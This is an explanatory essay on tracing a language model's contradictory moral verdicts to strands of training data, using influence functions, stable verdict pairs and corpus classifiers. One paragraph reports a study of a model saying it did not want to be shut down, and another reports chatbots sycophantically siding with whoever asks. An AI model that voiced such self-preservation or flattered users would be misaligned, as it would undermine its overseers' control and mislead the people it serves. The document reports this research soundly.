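# Tracing a language model's contradictory moral verdicts to their sources in training data

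## What it means to trace a moral verdict to training data

Training-data attribution is a family of methods for estimating how much particular documents in a language model's training data contributed to a particular output. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text, its corpus, to predict how a piece of writing continues. People ask these models moral questions, among others, and when a model answers that an act is wrong, attribution can in principle estimate which texts in the corpus made that answer more likely.

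Tracing a verdict to training data is most interesting where a model contradicts itself. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 129,156 judgments from four models and found that the verdicts on 37.9% of their dilemmas stayed the same under superficial rewording but flipped when the point of view changed. One explanation for such contradictions is that models learn from kinds of writing that disagree. Scripture, law, advice forums and academic philosophy settle moral questions in different ways, and a corpus drawn from the web contains all four.

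### One question, four kinds of text

A hypothetical model is asked, with no further context, whether it is wrong to lie to spare a friend's feelings, and it answers "wrong". The same model then reads a short story in which a woman gives a dull speech at her sister's wedding and asks a friend how it went, and the friend says it was lovely. Asked about the friend's lie, the model answers "permissible". The descriptions below of how each kind of text would tend to treat the question are also hypothetical, and are based on familiar positions rather than a count of documents.

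The Bible mostly condemns lying. One of the Ten Commandments forbids false witness against a neighbour, and a verse in Proverbs calls lying lips an abomination. But in Exodus, God rewards the Hebrew midwives who deceive Pharaoh to save newborn boys, and commentators have long argued over what that story permits.

A lawyer would have little objection to the wedding speech, because courts punish lies under oath, lies that cheat people out of money and lies that ruin a reputation, and the speech involves none of these. That doesn't make the speech morally permissible, but a model that has learned from both legal and moral judgments may not keep them apart.

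On forums such as Reddit's *Am I the Asshole*, where strangers judge who behaved badly in a quarrel, most commenters would probably side with the liar, because the speech was over, the woman wanted comfort, and an honest review would have helped nobody. They might side against the liar if the woman were about to give the speech again to a paying audience.

Academic philosophers disagree. In a 1797 essay, Immanuel Kant argued that no one has a right to lie, even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. A Kantian who agrees would find it hard to justify an exception for weddings. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, weighs the woman's comfort against any harm the lie does her later, and will usually permit the lie.

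Each of these four is a *strand*, a body of training text with its own way of settling moral questions. Verdicts do not correspond one-to-one with strands. Kant and the preacher both answer "wrong", for different reasons, while the philosophy strand contains both answers. Sorting documents only by verdict would therefore hide the difference between Kant's reasons and the preacher's, and sorting only by strand would group Kant with philosophers who reach the opposite verdict.

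### MacIntyre's fragments

The Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre (1929–2025) is a well-known defender of the idea that moral talk is a patchwork of older materials. His *After Virtue* (1981) begins with a thought experiment in which the public blames scientists for a series of environmental disasters. Mobs burn laboratories and lynch physicists, and a new government abolishes the teaching of science. Later, people try to revive science from what is left: single pages, half-chapters, and instruments whose use everyone has forgotten. In the passages reproduced in First Things' *The Achievement of Alasdair MacIntyre*, children memorise the surviving parts of the periodic table and recite Euclid's theorems as incantations, while adults argue about relativity and phlogiston with only a partial knowledge of each. Almost nobody realises that they are not doing science.

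MacIntyre hypothesizes that our moral language is in the same state of "grave disorder". Words such as "duty" and "ought" were once used within a way of life that included a shared view of what a human life is for, and people kept using them after that way of life disappeared. He liked to compare them with the Polynesian word "taboo". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* recounts the comparison, Polynesians told European visitors that certain practices were taboo but could not explain why, or exactly what the word meant; MacIntyre thinks modern Europeans explain themselves no more adequately when they call an act immoral and cite Kant or Mill in support.

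In the American dispute over abortion, one side starts from an interpretation of Christian ethics on which abortion is murder, and the other starts from rights or privacy. Each side's conclusion follows from its premises. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre*, the two sides lack a standard both would accept for choosing between the premises, because any standard on offer already presupposes that one side is right. Kenneth McIntyre's *Practical Reason and Teleology* quotes MacIntyre's central sentence on this point from *After Virtue*, which says that people who start from rival premises have "no rational way of weighing" them.

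The wedding speech shows the same structure on a small scale. The preacher appeals to God's commands and the consequentialist to outcomes, and it is hard to see what measurement would settle which appeal counts. According to an essay in Church Life Journal, MacIntyre holds that Kant, Hume and Kierkegaard all kept the traditional religious rules about promises, truth-telling and marital fidelity, then tried to justify them without religion. If so, two of the strands in the example have a common source, because Kant's ban on lying is part of the preacher's morality without its original justification.

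Critics have disputed nearly every part of MacIntyre's account. Meléndez, in *Macintyre's After Virtue and the Disagreement about Disagreement*, points out that Athenians of the fifth century BC already disagreed radically about morals, before there was an Aristotelian tradition to lose, and concludes that MacIntyre's complaint must be specifically about insoluble disagreement. Kenneth McIntyre accepts much of the account of the problem but doubts the solution, since he sees no single purpose that all human lives share. Others think moral debates never end because there are many legitimate ideas of a good life, and that no catastrophe is needed to explain this.

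The conjecture is that when a language model gives opposed verdicts on the same question, it has learned them from separate bodies of text. This borrows MacIntyre's claim that moral concepts of very different historical origins have outlived the contexts that gave them their point. It does not require most of what these critics dispute, including his blaming of the Enlightenment and his return to Aristotle, and no attribution score could provide evidence about either. In the constructed example, the documents that made "wrong" likelier in answer to the bare question would come largely from scripture and Kantian philosophy, and those that made "permissible" likelier after the wedding story would come largely from advice forums. MacIntyre's picture fits a language model more literally than it fits people, because the model has the vocabulary of the confessional, the courtroom and the seminar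 without having taken part in any of them.

The conjecture could easily be false. The same documents might lie behind both verdicts, and the change of wording alone might explain the difference. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva lean toward this explanation for the flips in their own study, since they think models treat the narrator's perspective as a cue about the social situation. The clash may also come from the subject matter. A model could fill gaps and correct errors if true statements formed a consistent, interlocking whole, but Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, questions whether they do in normative domains. If moral truths do not fit together in that way, a single careful author could reach both verdicts about the wedding speech, and so could a model trained only on that author's writing. It is also possible that one of the two verdicts owes little to the corpus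 and comes from the training that a developer adds afterwards.

### How the text gets into the model

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn text into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). These numbers are random at the start of *pretraining*. The training program takes a passage from the corpus, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

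Training does not reward agreement between documents. If sermons continue "a lie is" with "a sin", and forum comments continue "a white lie is" with "fine", training makes both continuations more probable, each in contexts like the one it came from. This is the main reason to take the conjecture seriously before doing any computation.

Pretraining yields a *base model*, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. To get a verdict from it, a researcher writes a text that stops just before the verdict and reads off the probabilities of "wrong" and "permissible" as the next word. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant by tuning it on chosen answers, preferences or rewards. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole sequence for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). These models go through three post-training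 steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate selected answers. In direct preference optimization, it learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and a scoring procedure rewards the good ones. Any of these steps could shift a verdict about white lies, even if the step used no scripture or forum threads.

The boundary between the two phases is blurred. Olmo 3's base models are pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then go through 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on material chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding, then another 50 or 100 billion to accustom them to long documents. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and worked-out reasoning into the midtraining data to prepare the model for later training. It is therefore slightly wrong to treat the finished base model as a record of what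 it learned from the web. Ai2 also releases the models from the end of each stage, so a researcher can use the one from before midtraining.

Attribution requires both the model and its training corpus. Many developers release open-weight models without the training data. Outsiders can run these models and inspect their parameters, but they cannot score documents they do not have. An *open-data model* comes with its training text. Ettinger and colleagues call theirs "fully open" and name Marin, Apertus and K2-V2 as others of the kind. Ai2 publishes a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned source text and, separately, the mix of about 6 trillion tokens that it prepared for training, in which some documents may occur several times. Attribution has to use the mix, because a document that appears only in the pool could not have influenced the model's verdicts.

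Researchers now have more open-data models to choose from. Ai2 released Olmo Hybrid, with 7 billion parameters, in March 2026, and on November 30 it added Olmicro, a suite of five base models of between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. In *Introducing Olmicro*, Wiggers (2026) presents the suite as a way to study language models on modest computing resources and compares it with Pythia, a 2023 suite that researchers have widely used to investigate how models memorise text and acquire abilities. With such a suite, a researcher can put the same moral question to models of several sizes that share one training recipe.

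### Three meanings of "source"

Suppose the model answers the bare question with "Yes. A kind lie is still a lie." The source of this answer could mean a text that resembles it, a text whose removal from the training data would have changed it, or the tradition it belongs to. People switch between these meanings without noticing, which can make the conjecture look much better supported than it is.

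Resemblance is the easiest link to establish, since a search can turn up a sermon that contains nearly the same words as the model's verdict. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls this kind of link corroborative, meaning that the document supports the output whether or not the model trained on it. The sermon would still corroborate the verdict if it had gone online a year after training ended. It would also corroborate the same sentence from a different model equally well, so the link doesn't show how either model came to its answer.

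The same paper calls the link between a training document and an output contributive if a model trained without the document would no longer produce a matching answer. Such a document scores 1, and every other training document scores 0. An answer can match by using the same words or by making the same claims. The second test is the right one for moral verdicts, since "that would be wrong" and "you shouldn't do it" express one verdict in different words.

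To apply the definition literally, a researcher would have to delete the sermon, retrain the model from scratch and repeat the question. Ettinger and colleagues report that the base training of their 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors, so doing this for each document is impractical. The all-or-nothing score is also too coarse. Removing one sermon might lower the probability of "wrong" from 0.700 to 0.699 (the figures are invented), which counts as zero under the definition, even though thousands of such small effects could together account for the entire verdict. Researchers therefore estimate the size of each document's effect. *Influence functions*, a technique from classical statistics, approximate without retraining how an output would change if one training document counted slightly more.

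Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) reported results from applying influence functions to pretrained models of up to 52 billion parameters. A small fraction of the data accounted for most of the influence on a typical output, but any single passage contributed very little. For the wedding speech, a researcher should therefore expect to find no decisive sermon, and should add up influence over whole groups of documents.

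Anthropic's study also gives an example of passages influencing an output without closely resembling it. One output it examined was a model's statement that it did not want to be shut down. In the model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared strings of words with the output, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise unrelated to it. In the model with 52 billion, they were about survival instinct and humanlike emotions in AIs. By analogy, the texts that push a large model towards "permissible" may never mention weddings or white lies; they may be about tact, or about comforting people.

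This makes the choice of model harder. The Olmicro models take little compute to study, but they fall in the size range where Anthropic's team mostly found overlapping words. A null result in a 1-billion-parameter model might mean only that the model is too small to draw on a moral tradition. The comparison is loose, since small models of 2026 learn from far more text than those of 2023 and may generalise better for their size. It is still a reason to repeat any such test on a model like the larger Olmo 3 before accepting a negative result.

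The remaining meaning is tradition, which no retraining could reveal. The most influential document might turn out to be a forum comment in which a churchgoer writes, "the Bible says don't lie, so you were wrong". It belongs to the advice strand because of where it appeared, but to scripture because of its premise. A law review article may defend a rule on Kant's grounds, but if MacIntyre is right about Kant, the rule is older than Kant and religious in origin. MacIntyre would also resist identifying a tradition with a set of documents. For him, traditions give practices and individual lives their historical context, and a practice is something people do together, like medicine or chess, with its own standards of excellence. A corpus holds only the written traces of these traditions and practices. Deciding which tradition a document carries requires interpretation, and two competent readers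 may disagree.

The conjecture requires that certain documents influenced the two verdicts and that those documents belong, on some defensible reading, to different traditions. Looking for documents that resemble the verdicts is an easy way to find candidates, but resemblance doesn't establish either claim.

### The order of work

To test the conjecture, the researcher first needs pairs of prompts that pose the same moral question but consistently get opposed answers from the same model. There is no point in tracing an answer that changes when the same prompt is repeated. The researcher then divides the corpus into strands, finishing before anyone looks at a score, because it would otherwise be too tempting to move the churchgoer's comment to whichever strand makes the result tidier. Finally, the researcher scores documents for their effect on each verdict and averages the scores within each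 strand.

The scores are estimates and can be wrong, so the researcher removes some of the supposedly influential text, retrains a model small enough to make this practical, and checks whether the verdict changes as predicted. Finally, the researcher interprets the results, allowing for the possibility that post-training produced one of the verdicts even though training on the corpus had favored the opposite one.

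## Choosing contradictory verdicts that are stable enough to trace

A language model usually picks each word at random, in proportion to the probabilities it computes. Suppose a model asked about a white lie gives "wrong" a probability of 0.52 and "permissible" 0.48. Asked a hundred times, it will answer "wrong" about 52 times and contradict that answer the other times. All hundred answers come from the same parameters and probabilities, and only the random draw differs.

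Attribution cannot separate such answers, because it estimates how a document changes their probabilities. This change can conveniently be measured in the *log-odds of "wrong"*, the logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability of "wrong" to its probability of "permissible", which here is about 0.08. A sermon that raises this number supports "wrong" exactly as much as it opposes "permissible". Scoring documents for each answer would therefore produce the same list with the signs reversed. The list might explain why the two probabilities are nearly equal, but it could not identify different sources for the two answers.

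A *verdict pair* avoids this problem. It consists of two prompts on the same question that reliably get opposite answers. The log-odds are well above zero for one prompt and well below zero for the other, and a document can affect the two values differently.

### What flips a verdict on a Reddit post

The study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva is a good guide to where such pairs might turn up. They collected 2,939 posts from *Am I the Asshole*, all from January to March 2025, to reduce the chance that the models had trained on them. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or whether more information was needed. A fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote each post in eleven ways meant to leave the conflict intact. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all 100 did.

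Each model first judged every original post three times, and its most frequent verdict became the baseline. GPT-4.1 gave three identical verdicts on 96.1% of posts and DeepSeek on 86.6%. The remaining posts got inconsistent verdicts even though their text had not changed. For 200 posts, the researchers also drew fifteen answers from each model and computed the normalized entropy, −Σ p log p / log 5, where p is the share of answers in each of the five categories. It is 0 when all fifteen answers agree and 1 when they spread evenly across the categories. DeepSeek averaged 0.157, close to the 0.15 that results when one answer in fifteen differs from the rest, and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043.

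Three of the rewrites were surface edits, such as an added remark about the weather. They flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the range that rerunning an unchanged prompt produces, so there is nothing to trace in those flips.

Six rewrites added a persuasive cue, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted", and flipped 10.8% of verdicts. These flips are also poor candidates, because other people's opinions may be evidence about what happened, and a model that changes its verdict on new evidence has not contradicted itself. The cues did not always push verdicts in the intended direction. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. When the rewrite replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models went from blaming no one to blaming him.

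The remaining two rewrites changed the point of view and flipped 24.3% of verdicts. One kept the first person but removed the forum's slang, and the other turned the narrator into "the main person". These flips suit tracing best because their rate is well above the noise and the two versions may resemble different training text. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva observe that a colloquial first-person account and a formal third-person one may occupy very different regions of the training distribution. If so, the verdicts on the two versions could draw on different kinds of text, as the conjecture requires. The natural candidates are the 37.9% of dilemmas whose verdicts stayed the same under surface edits but flipped with point of view. That share is higher than the flip rate, presumably because each dilemma had several chances to flip, across four models and two rewrites. A researcher who needs both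 verdicts from one model will probably find fewer candidates.

Some of the 24.3% flip rate may come from the answer labels. According to the study's appendix, the model chose between "You're the Asshole" and "Not the Asshole" for an original post but between "Main_At_Fault" and "Others_At_Fault" for a third-person one. Both prompts in a verdict pair should offer the same answers.

The way the question was asked affected the verdicts more than the story did. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 1,200 texts, balanced by kind of rewrite and by verdict, and varied only the protocol. In the three structured protocols, the model gave its verdict before explaining it, explained first, or received its instructions in the system prompt, a message that sets the task before the user writes. Agreement between these protocols was 67.6%. In a free-form version, the model saw only the dilemma, and a classifier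 extracted a verdict from its reply. The abstract reports that only 35.7% of cases matched "across all three protocols". This figure appears to include the free-form version, since the appendix gives 59% to 68% agreement for each of the four models when all three protocols are structured.

Verdict flips caused by a change in protocol are unsuitable for tracing, because moving an instruction doesn't change the moral content of the question. Flips that appear with free-form answers are especially likely to mislead. With free-form answers, the share of verdicts blaming only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and about a fifth of replies to the original posts gave no verdict. The classifier also agreed with each of two human readers on only about half of a validation sample. If the researcher offered answer options with the bare question but not with the request for advice, the difference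 in format alone could produce an apparent contradiction.

### Flips that repeat but have another cause

Repeating a question reveals random answers, but a verdict can also flip every time for reasons unrelated to the morality of the act. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether irrelevant material changes verdicts, using 30 short narratives and 30 images, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. One unpleasant narrative describes a foul-smelling drunk who grabs the reader's sleeve at a train station. The researchers left out extreme events such as a death in the family, which might excuse someone from a duty. They put each narrative before moral questions from three collections: short choices between two actions, Reddit dilemmas, and everyday situations to judge as good, acceptable or wrong. Gemma-3-4B,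 Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1 answered the questions. For the two-action choices, the researchers averaged the probabilities over both orders of the options.

In ambiguous choices, the narratives changed the probability of an action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average. In clear cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, the effect varied much more between models. Unpleasant narratives changed GPT-4.1's probability of the moral action by only 1.4 points but cut Llama's from 96% to 66%. Only part of that drop came from mood, since neutral narratives also lowered Llama's probability, to 75%. The largest effect was in everyday situations, where an unpleasant narrative raised Gemma's average probability of "wrong" from 51% to nearly 100%. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help.

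Shaw and colleagues also ran a classifier over the models' explanations of their Reddit verdicts, to detect appeals to values such as care, fairness and loyalty. The mix of values typically shifted by less than two points, even where verdicts changed. Explanations are weak evidence of what caused a verdict, but this result is consistent with the narratives acting through something other than moral content. Such a flip may still have a source in the corpus. The researchers suggest that stories often use bad experiences to excuse bad behaviour, so attribution might lead to fiction about people having a terrible day rather than to scripture or philosophy.

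A model asked for advice in the first person may also side with whoever is asking. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) gave four chatbots 1,000 conflicts, told once by each party. DeepSeek cleared both narrators in 82.3% of pairs when accessed through its programming interface, but in 43.0% through the consumer app. How a researcher accesses a model can therefore greatly change how contradictory it looks.

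The form of the answer can affect a verdict as much as who asks the question. Saying yes to "Is it wrong?" and no to "Is it permissible?" express the same verdict, so a model that consistently judges an act wrong should give both answers. Suppose it says yes to the first question 80% of the time but no to the second only 30% of the time. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates the model's moral stance from its bias towards "yes". The stance is 0.8 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.1, on a scale from −1 (always permissible) to +1 (always wrong), and the bias is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. These answers therefore reflect a strong bias towards "yes" and almost no stance on the lie.

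Across twenty dilemmas and ten recent models, Huang found some bias of this kind in every configuration. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning off, had a pull of −0.91, mostly towards the word "no" and partly towards the option printed last. Reversing the question barely affected GPT-5.6-Luna, but when neutral labels such as A and B replaced "yes" and "no", it showed a pull of +0.42 towards affirming whatever it was asked about. The bias was largest where a model was close to undecided and vanished where it was firmly decided, which is a good reason to set strict pass marks.

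*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes presenting options in both orders as standard practice, but this is not enough. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma model to argue well about moral dilemmas. Before training, reversing the options flipped 14.3% of its verdicts on ambiguous cases. After training, it flipped 6.6%. But the model still sided with both narrators of a conflict in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training.

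### Two prompts and their pass marks

Both prompts in a pair have to describe the same lie. The general question from the first section, whether it is wrong to lie to spare a friend's feelings, can't be one of them, because someone can consistently think such lies are generally wrong and still excuse a particular one. The bare question becomes "Is it wrong or permissible to tell a friend that her dull wedding speech was lovely, to spare her feelings?" The request for advice becomes "My friend gave a dull speech at her sister's wedding and asked me how it went. I said it was lovely, because I didn't want to hurt her. Was that wrong or permissible?"

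The prompts still differ in style, which control queries will have to allow for when the researcher computes influence. They should at least share a language, because verdicts that differ between languages are harder to match to training text. The researcher then tests each candidate pair in this order, with pass marks fixed in advance:

1. Repeat each prompt 20 times, each time in a fresh conversation. At least 18 answers to one prompt must be "wrong", and at least 18 to the other "permissible".
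2. Write ten paraphrases of each prompt that keep its style and its facts. At least nine must get the original verdict.
3. Reverse the order of the options, and replace the words with the neutral labels A and B. All four combinations of order and labelling must agree.
4. Put a pleasant, a neutral and an unpleasant passage about something unrelated before each prompt. The verdict must survive all three.
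5. Retell the request for advice from the other side, so that the woman who gave the speech asks whether her friend was wrong. The verdict on the lie must stay the same.

The cutoffs are a matter of judgment. If the model answers "wrong" to a prompt half the time, the chance of getting 18 or more matching answers out of 20 is about 4 in 10,000, but a prompt that gets "wrong" 80% of the time still passes about once in five. With an open-weight model and a one-word answer, the researcher can read the answer's probability directly instead of repeating the prompt. A 90% cutoff then corresponds to log-odds of about 2.2 or −2.2, depending on the verdict.

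The counts below are invented. Each cell gives the number of "wrong" answers to the bare question, followed by the number of "permissible" answers to the request for advice. A dash means the pair had already failed.

| Act | Repeats (of 20) | Paraphrases (of 10) | Orders and labels (of 4) | Unrelated passages (of 3) | Other party asks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praising the dull speech | 20, 19 | 10, 9 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 | permissible | keep |
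| Keeping extra change from a shop | 19, 11 | – | – | – | – | drop |
| Reading a teenager's diary | 20, 18 | 10, 6 | – | – | – | drop |
| Skipping a cousin's wedding | 18, 19 | 9, 9 | 4, 2 | – | – | drop |
| Calling in sick to rest | 20, 20 | 10, 9 | 4, 4 | 3, 1 | – | drop |
| Telling a friend's secret to her sister | 19, 20 | 9, 10 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 | wrong | drop |

Of the cases that fail, the one about the secret is the easiest to mistake for a suitable choice, because its two verdicts are as stable as those on the speech. But the model excuses telling the secret when the person who told it asks, and condemns the same act when the friend asks. The original contradiction may come more from who was asking than from any body of moral writing.

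Only opposed verdicts count, since differences in reasoning are too easy to find. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) prompted three small open models about a comforting lie to a mother with dementia, using three questions that all appealed to duty. They found contradictions in seven of the nine pairs of answers (78%). In their worked example, however, both answers treat the lie as possibly justified but conflict on what makes the choice correct. The result does suggest that a model's reasons can shift even within a single ethical school.

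### What the surviving pairs leave out

The procedure needs only about 75 short answers per pair, so computing is a minor concern. Its main drawback is that it discards most of the contradictions that prompted the inquiry. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts of "no one at fault" flipped 54.0% of the time, compared with only 8.9% for verdicts against the other party. Instability was concentrated in ambiguous cases, where the models' verdicts also varied under repetition, and the first test removes those cases.

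The five tests also reject some good pairs. If each prompt produced its expected verdict 95% of the time regardless of wording, the pair would pass all five tests only about a third of the time. At 99%, it would pass about 85% of the time. In the pairs that remain, the model almost always gives one verdict in one style and the opposite verdict in another. These pairs are also the most likely to fit the conjecture, so a clean result on them would not show that the model's contradictions usually come from rival traditions. The researcher should report how many candidates failed each test alongside any result.

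Very few contradictory pairs, or none, may pass a 90% probability threshold in a base model. Shaw and colleagues found that, on clear-cut choices, the base versions of their three small models gave the moral action a probability of 65% to 73%, compared with 96% to 98% after instruction tuning. The researcher could lower the threshold to 75%, or log-odds of about 1.1, but should choose it before looking at any influence scores. The researcher also has to find new pairs in the open-data model they intend to trace, because the four models in the Reddit study do not have public training corpora.

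## Dividing the corpus into scripture, law, advice and philosophy

Olmo 3's pretraining mix contains 3.87 billion documents, of which 3.15 billion are web pages. Nobody can sort that many by hand, so a program has to label them, and people have to check a sample of the labels.

The definition of each strand should state how its documents settle moral questions. A document counts as scripture if it appeals to a sacred text or God's commands, and as law if it appeals to a statute, a precedent or a legal right. It counts as advice if it judges how particular people behaved in a situation someone describes, and as philosophy if it argues from general principles and answers objections to them. Most web pages don't settle a moral question and need a fifth label, "none".

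### What WebOrganizer offers

No public tool applies exactly these definitions, but WebOrganizer comes close enough to start from. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) introduced the tool, which gives each web page one of 24 topics for its subject matter and one of 24 formats for its style, purpose and origin. A Reddit thread about the wedding speech would probably get the topic Social Life and the format Comment Section. Researchers can also use the 576 possible pairs as *bins*, groups of documents over which they average influence scores.

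Wettig and colleagues drafted the categories from existing web directories. They used the language model Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct to sort sample pages, then read the results and revised the definitions. For example, they merged comment sections with discussion forums because models distinguished the two with low confidence. Running such a large model on a whole corpus would cost too much, so they trained a classifier with 140 million parameters to reproduce its labels. They trained the classifier first on a million labels from a smaller Llama model and then on 80,000 from the large one. They then used it to label a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens.

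The test of the classifier used only pages where the large model, Llama, gave one category a probability of at least 75%, which was 86% of pages for topic and 79% for format. The classifier matched Llama's topic on 93.5% of these pages and its format on 91.8%. In the worst categories, agreement fell to 87.1% for topic and 80.5% for format. The classifier therefore imitates Llama well, but the test leaves out ambiguous pages and doesn't compare the labels with human judgments, so if both models mistake a sermon for a memoir, that counts as a success.

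The table shows the topics and formats nearest to each strand, with their shares of the 200-billion-token corpus.

| Strand | Nearest topic | Nearest formats | Estimated share of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripture | Religion (4.8%) | Nonfiction Writing (6.6%), Audio Transcript (2.5%) | 0.44% |
| Law | Crime & Law (3.1%) | Academic Writing (2.7%), Audio Transcript (2.5%) | 0.16% |
| Advice | Social Life (4.8%) | Comment Section (8.3%), Q&A Forum (0.8%) | 0.44% |
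| Philosophy | Literature (4.9%) | Academic Writing (2.7%) | 0.13% |

Wettig and colleagues give shares for topics and formats separately. The last column multiplies them, which is accurate only if topic and format are independent. Overall they are nearly independent, with a normalized mutual information of about 0.10 on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (redundant). The estimate can still be off for individual pairs. For example, questions about relationships probably appear in comment threads more often than they would if topic and format were independent.

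Some of these cells are poor matches. Philosophy shares the Literature topic with linguistics and literary criticism, so moral philosophy must be well below 0.13%. The Legal Notices format (0.6%) is meant for privacy policies and terms of service rather than laws. Crime & Law excludes litigation, which goes under Finance & Business, and lawmaking, which goes under Politics. No format obviously fits the text of the Bible.

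For Olmo 3, a researcher would have to add the formats, because Ettinger and colleagues used only the topics, which they assigned with a simpler and faster classifier. The shares will also differ, since they greatly increased the proportion of science and software among the web pages, which reduced the shares of religion and relationships. Much of the academic philosophy is probably in a separate collection of 83.8 million PDFs. The crawler that gathered them did not bypass paywalls, so many journal articles will be missing.

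### Library codes

The Dewey Decimal system can do part of this sorting because it gives ethics, the Bible and law their own numbers. In *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), Hojel, Pust and colleagues labelled 23.6 billion web documents with codes modelled on Dewey's. A first digit of 1 means philosophy or psychology, and 2 means religion. A second digit narrows these to ethics (17) or the Bible (22), and law is 34. To keep philosophy without the psychology, a researcher can follow *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026), which counts 100–129, 140–149 and 160–199 as philosophy.

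Hojel and colleagues measured the reliability of their labels with a variant of Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance: κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. The correction matters most when most documents get the same label. Suppose two readers each label 70% of documents "none" and divide the rest equally among the four strands. They would agree on 51% of documents by chance, so if they agree on 85%, kappa is only 0.69.

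On about 2,000 random pages, the classifier's agreement with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rather than with people, fell from a kappa of 0.88 for one digit to 0.81 for two and 0.63 for three. Two digits are enough to identify ethics, the Bible and law. These figures somewhat overstate agreement, because each page could get a second label and one shared label counted as a match. The classifier is public, and at its reported speed of about 70 documents per second per processor, labeling Olmo 3's web pages would take about 12,000 processor-hours.

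### Hard cases

A sermon about lying that a pastor posts on a relationship forum is still scripture by the definitions above, because it rests on a commandment. If a reader of a church website asks about the wedding speech and the reply weighs the two women's feelings without mentioning God, the reply is advice.

Legal blogs often mix kinds of argument within a paragraph. A lawyer might explain that keeping extra change from a shop can count as theft, then add that it is a rotten thing to do to a cashier whose till has to balance. The first point is law and the second is closer to advice, so a single label for the paragraph would leave one of them out.

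Philosophers quote scripture, sometimes at length. Kierkegaard built *Fear and Trembling* around Abraham's readiness to sacrifice Isaac. A useful test for whether such a text is philosophy is whether its argument would still work if the author had invented the story. An essay that uses Abraham to explore whether a duty could ever override ethics would pass, but one that concludes God may command anything because Genesis shows him doing it would fail, since it relies on Genesis as evidence.

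Laws that restrict Sunday trading descend from a religious day of rest, but they belong to the law strand because their text relies on the authority of a legislature. If texts were classified by ancestry, much of the criminal law would move to scripture, and so would Kant's ban on lying, if MacIntyre is right about Kant. The researcher would then be assuming an answer to a question about traditions that the study is supposed to investigate.

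### Source, topic or style of argument

All these cases come out differently depending on whether the label follows a document's source, its topic or its style of moral argument.

A text's source is the easiest to establish, because most web pages come with an address. But lists of known sites cover only the largest. In the corpus that Wettig and colleagues labelled, about 18,500 web domains had more than 1,000 documents each, and 14.7 million had fewer. A list could include the big Bible sites and forums but would miss most parish blogs. Rewriting can also obscure a text's source. For Olmo 3's midtraining, GPT-4o mini turned discussions from academic Reddit forums into multiple-choice questions, which no longer read like forum posts.

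Lists of sites are more useful for checking other labels. Hojel and colleagues picked 42 mathematics web addresses by hand and found that their code for mathematics matched 97.6% of the pages there but only 0.52% of all documents. A researcher could do the same with sermon archives and open-access philosophy journals.

Every page can be sorted by topic, but this does not separate moral argument from other writing on the same subject. An archaeologist's article on the date of the Exodus, for example, may be classed as Religion though it contains nothing about whether the midwives were right to deceive Pharaoh.

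The conjecture is about style of argument, which existing labels are unlikely to capture. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) measures narrative features, such as conflict and the use of a character's point of view, in 3.7 million documents. The spread of scores within a typical source was 0.96 times the spread in the whole corpus. The ratio was 0.92 for topics and 0.89 for formats, so knowing a page's category revealed little about its narrative style. Moral argument may follow topic more closely than storytelling does, but a researcher would have to show that before using topic as a substitute for style of argument.

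The best plan is probably to label each text's style of argument directly, using topics and library codes only to find candidate texts. A large model can label a sample according to the definitions, and a small classifier can then be trained on those labels, as with WebOrganizer. Source, topic and format should stay in the data as separate columns.

Format especially needs its own column because it may affect attribution scores. Many attribution methods compare *gradients*, the directions in which different texts would push a model's parameters during training. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) tested eight models from four families and found that gradients aligned closely when answers had a similar format, even if the tasks were different, while alignment between dissimilar formats was near zero even for the same task. The experiments used answers to benchmark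 questions, and web pages may behave differently. Still, if nearly all the advice in a corpus comes from comment threads, a high score for advice could mean only that the query looks like a comment thread. A researcher who has recorded format can compare sermons in threads with sermons in essays.

### Copies

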